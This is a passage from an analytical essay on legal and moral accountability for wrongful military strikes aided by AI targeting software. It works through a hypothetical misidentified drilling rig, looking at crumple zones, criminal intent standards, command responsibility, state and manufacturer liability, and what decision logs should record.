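- A gap in *culpability* means that nobody deserves blame, because everyone has a legitimate excuse. The operator has one here, but the commander does not.
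- A gap in *moral accountability* means that people cannot explain their own actions to one another. The commander can tell the relatives that the software reported a launcher, but not why it did.
- A gap in *public accountability* means that citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. It widens when a private company writes the software and keeps its workings secret.
- A gap in *active responsibility* means that people do not recognise, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm in the first place. The procurement official may have thought that testing was the developer's job.

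All four can occur even when a machine only recommends. Punishing the commander would address culpability, but the victims' relatives would still have no explanation, and the next unit would still be using software that cannot recognise a drilling rig.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

An inquiry may also blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

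One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter. The incomplete story was easy to believe partly because the operators did make that mistake.

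Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the charge had some basis, but a person at fault can still take blame that belongs partly to others.

After the hypothetical strike, the operator is the most likely crumple zone. A press release could truthfully report that "an operator reviewed the detection", leaving readers to assume that the operator could have stopped the attack. To judge whether blame is fair, an investigator should ask what information a person had, how long they had to consider it, and what they could change. The operator had little information, time or power. The commander was not so limited, and would be a crumple zone only if the summary had omitted the score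 and the proposal as well as the mast.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon make a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. This would prevent people from shifting blame to one another, but it could also mean choosing in advance who will be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The designated person should at least be able to order another look and stop the attack. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) likewise holds the human user of a decision-support system ultimately responsible, but adds that the user must be able to trace how the system produced its results and that engineers are responsible for developing the methods.

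### Is there really a gap?

One reply is that commanders are responsible for choosing to use a tool. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to Sparrow's case, arguing that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon keeps control because nothing would have happened without that decision. This establishes the commander's control but not their knowledge, since nobody may have disclosed the system's defects. The reply is much stronger for the hypothetical strike, because the commander chose to attack this particular vehicle after learning that the software itself left a 30% chance of error.

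Trsek, a US Air Force officer, places responsibility with whoever sets the confidence threshold and accepts the risk. He thinks it absurd to blame a fighter pilot for an electronic identification that the pilot's senses cannot verify. Suppose a headquarters authorised attacks at a score of 70% and units carried out 40 of them. About 12 would be wrongful if the scores were accurate, but about 36 would be wrongful in the district where a score of 70% means an 11% chance of a launcher. The headquarters clearly answers for the 12, because it accepted that risk. Whether it also answers for the other 24 depends on whether it should have tested the scores in that district.

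The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some gaps in culpability will remain. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, Simpson and Müller argue that society tolerates bridge collapses that happen although everyone took reasonable precautions, and could tolerate AI failures too if they were as rare as is technically feasible and the risk to each person was as low as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable care with AI involves. That is a fair objection to the general theory, but the invented case is easier because a force that refused an eight-minute look without a good reason had not reduced the risk as far as it could.

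Others see the problem as a lack of proof. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) observes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI systems can record the information considered and the options rejected. In the invented case, a log could prove that the commander received the proposal and refused it. If an analyst had instead made the suggestion aloud, an investigator might have had only the analyst's and commander's conflicting memories.

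Logs are useful only if someone wants to act on them. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, by Küsters and Conradie, lists political resistance to accountability among the things that undermine human oversight. Such resistance can also occur without AI. In December 2021 the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted recommendations to punish nobody for the Kabul drone strike. The decision may have reflected a lack of will or a sincere judgment that nobody's errors deserved punishment, but outsiders cannot tell which while the full report remains classified.

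*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares mistakes by autonomous weapons with human mistakes, which often go unpunished too. The article argues that nobody should accept the existing accountability gap as inevitable. The comparison is also hard to make cleanly now that software influences so many human decisions.

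In the hypothetical strike, then, the main obstacles are proving who was at fault and being willing to hold them responsible. There would be a gap in responsibility even in principle if everyone, including the people who tested and bought the software, had acted reasonably on what they knew. It might then be right to blame nobody, but the relatives would still be owed an explanation and help.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

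Prosecutors cannot charge the software for a wrongful strike. States in the UN talks on conventional weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) explains that AI lacks the awareness that criminal guilt requires and cannot experience punishment.

A human defendant's liability depends heavily on which mental state the law requires. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), to which the United States and Israel are not parties, generally requires intent and knowledge. The commentary on Additional Protocol I and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accept *recklessness*, which here means foreseeing and accepting that civilians may be the victims. A country's own law could also punish *negligence*, the failure to notice a serious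 risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

The table applies these standards to the charge of attacking civilians. It is a simplification, since courts differ on the details.

| The commander's state of mind | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the people there were civilians and meant to attack them | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Thought that the vehicle might be civilian and accepted the risk | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
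| Trusted the label and never considered a mistake, though a careful officer would have | Not guilty | Usually not guilty | Guilty |
| Took every reasonable step and was still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, analyses a very similar case in which a drone asks permission to fire on a supposed military vehicle, the operator agrees, and the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. If the operator believed the drone, they did not know the car was civilian and so lacked the guilty mind the ICC statute requires. The mistake has to be honest but need not be reasonable, although a court may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest.

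Automation bias can protect a defendant even where recklessness is enough to convict. An officer who trusts the software completely is unaware of any risk and so does not consciously accept one. The law may therefore acquit an officer who never considered the risk but convict a colleague who had doubts and went ahead, and only a negligence standard reliably covers both.

A proposal for another look makes it harder for the commander to claim complete trust. It identifies a doubt and a way to reduce it, so a commander who read and refused it probably belongs in the second row of the table. That would be enough for recklessness but probably not for the ICC's usual standard, because a 30% doubt is far from knowledge. The scholar Tim McFarland has suggested treating *wilful blindness* as knowledge, which would cover a commander who strongly suspected that the vehicle was a rig and refused the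 look to avoid finding out. As of 2023, Coco knew of no ICC decision that had accepted this idea. Even if the court did accept it, the commander might still lack the intent to attack civilians.

The score's local accuracy could matter more. Coco notes an argument that people have the knowledge needed for criminal liability if they take a system trained in one environment and use it in another where it predictably fails. A commander who knew that a score of 70% meant an 11% chance of a launcher could hardly call a civilian target a remote possibility. But if the force never measured the local figure, nobody had that knowledge, so a criminal law that requires knowledge gives the force little reason to measure it.

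The deaths in the house raise a separate charge of causing civilian harm that is clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The ICC's rules require that the attacker actually judged the harm to be excessive, and a commander who never considered who lived there made no such judgment.

Military discipline can cover some of this conduct. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, a much lesser offence than a war crime. The military itself decides whether to bring the charge.

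### What command responsibility covers

The legal doctrine of command responsibility covers commanders who knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes, or were about to, and who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is narrower than the common use of the term, which often means that commanders answer for everything that happens under them. The officer who ordered the hypothetical strike would answer for giving the order, so the doctrine matters mainly for that officer's superiors.

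Command responsibility may not extend to commanders in these cases. On the usual view, as Coco explains, the subordinate must be a human being who has committed a crime. Software does not qualify, and neither does an officer whose honest mistake was not a crime. A general who allowed automation bias to spread can therefore escape responsibility under the doctrine when that bias leads a junior officer to make such a mistake. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed separating the forbidden act from the guilt of whoever performed it, which would let the doctrine cover such cases, but courts have not adopted this.

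*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before it does harm. In the invented case, however, another unit had already reported two mislabelled rigs. A general who had read those reports and told units to continue as before would have some responsibility for that decision, whatever happened to the charge against the junior officer. Coco's later article gives a starker example in which a general dismisses known misidentifications and deploys an autonomous weapon that then destroys a school.

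Some scholars would adapt other doctrines. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes Paola Gaeta's suggestion that an autonomous weapon could count as an unwitting intermediary through which a person commits a crime. The person would need enough control over the circumstances and would have to foresee the likely outcome. This approach adds little when a commander orders the strike directly, but it might help prosecute someone who deliberately corrupted the labels, knowing that an unsuspecting commander would rely on them.

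Legislators could also change the required mental state. Jens Ohlin has proposed an offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Coco suggests considering negligence or even *strict liability*, which requires no guilty mind, perhaps with lower sentences. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) opposes strict liability. Strict liability would convict the careful commander in the last row of the table and make it even easier to blame the operator for the system's failures. Negligence seems the better choice because it depends on whether a reasonable officer would have taken the second look.

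### Claims against the state and the manufacturer

Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. The state is responsible even if the analyst, the commander and the procurement official each contributed only a small failure, because all three acted for it.

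However, a wrongful death does not automatically make the state liable. If the commander had done everything feasible to verify the target, the strike might have been a tragic mistake but not a violation. The decision to decline a further look is also evidence that the state's forces failed in their duty to verify. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* discusses Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would address the gap left by autonomous weapons by holding states responsible rather than individuals.

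The family's relatives would still face serious obstacles. International claims normally pass between governments, and the relatives' own government may have other priorities. Foreign courts generally cannot hear claims against a state over what its armed forces did in war. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States took nearly eight years to agree to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, and it did so without admitting legal liability. Voluntary payments like this can help people sooner than a trial, but they may come without any finding about what went wrong.

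Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) examined whether a programmer, manufacturer or commander would be held legally responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. Manufacturers of American weapons usually are not. Relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

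Contractors have another defence under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*. It generally protects a manufacturer if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The developer in the example could point to page 40 of the manual. The defence gives developers a good reason to disclose defects, but it can also block the relatives' claim against the developer when they already cannot sue the government. It may be weaker for commercial software that the government bought without specifying the design. Even then, the relatives would need evidence that is probably classified.

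### What the record should contain

All these claims depend on what people knew at the time, and an investigator may arrive months later. For the invented strike, the force would need to have kept:

- *The software version and its settings*, including the list of labels and the thresholds. An updated model might score the same picture at 40%, which would reveal nothing about why the old one reported 70%.
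- *The inputs*: the original video, the radar contacts and any database entries, each with its date. The cropped still may leave out the drilling crew.
- *Every recommendation to look and its fate*. The log should separate "declined" from "expired" and "never opened".
- *What each person's screen showed*. The system may have stored the 70% while the commander saw only the word "launcher".
- *The review time*, including which clips each person played and when they decided.
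- *The reasons*, in the words of whoever made the decision and written before the result was known.
- *Anything that arrived after approval*, such as a late picture, and who received it.

Someone outside the unit should hold a copy that the unit cannot alter. The June draft of the 2027 defence bill would require records of target selection data and logic, but this list also covers what people saw and did.

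Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep human-readable traces of their reasoning. An image classifier typically produces none, and Responsible Statecraft argues that nobody can cross-examine an algorithm about the basis for a strike. That is only partly true if the force has kept the software and its inputs. A human witness could not repeat the original decision under altered conditions, but an investigator could cover the mast in the picture and run the old version of the software again. If the score fell from 70% to 10%, the software had probably mistaken the mast for launch tubes.

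Without the record, everyone involved can give an account that nobody can check. The commander could claim never to have seen the proposal, the developer could blame the settings, and the force could update the software and announce that it had fixed the problem. The victims' relatives may not even learn that software was involved. Shabibi reports that the public learned of Maven's part in the Barisha strike only seven years later. If the public cannot tell which strikes used AI, it cannot compare their error rates with those of other strikes. For every strike it admits harmed civilians, a force could disclose whether software labelled the target and whether anyone had declined to collect more intelligence, while still protecting its secrets.

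### Careful or defensive?

Commanders may decide differently if they know the log records each time they decline a drone's recommendation to look again. Coco reports that early laboratory research found people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their decisions, but that this finding is disputed. One reason for doubt is the staff-selection study in which stressing people's responsibility made no significant difference. None of this research tested commanders whose refusals were logged.

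Coco also suggests requiring operators to explain why they approved a machine's target or chose not to veto it. A similar rule for rejecting a drone's recommendation to collect more intelligence would have required the commander in the example to give a better reason than "time".

But a commander can also protect themselves by accepting every proposal. Suppose a commander currently declines 40 looks a month. Ten of them would each have been worth 0.33, on the scale where missing a military vehicle costs 1, and the other 30 would have been worth nothing. Diverting the drone costs 0.1 each time. A careful commander who starts accepting only the ten useful looks gains 2.3. A defensive one who accepts all 40 loses 0.7, and leaves convoys without cover 30 times for no benefit. (These figures are invented, and in practice nobody could pick out the useful looks so neatly.)

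A commander worried about blame might also call the collection manager first and learn informally that no drone is free, so that the log never contains a refusal.

A force can reduce these incentives by also requiring a short reason for accepting a look that takes a drone away from another task. Reviewers outside the unit should examine a sample of acceptances and refusals, including many that ended well. They should judge each decision on what the commander knew at the time, ideally before learning the outcome. If reviewers read only the refusals that preceded a disaster, commanders will reasonably conclude that only refusing a look puts them at risk of blame.

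The US military's safety investigations of aircraft accidents offer a partial model. They are confidential and separate from inquiries that can lead to punishment, so that crews will speak frankly. A similar arrangement could encourage an analyst to admit having left the mast out of the summary. Confidentiality should cover what people tell the safety investigators afterwards, but prosecutors should still have access to the log. Otherwise a commander could keep proof of a reckless refusal from prosecutors by handing it to the safety team.
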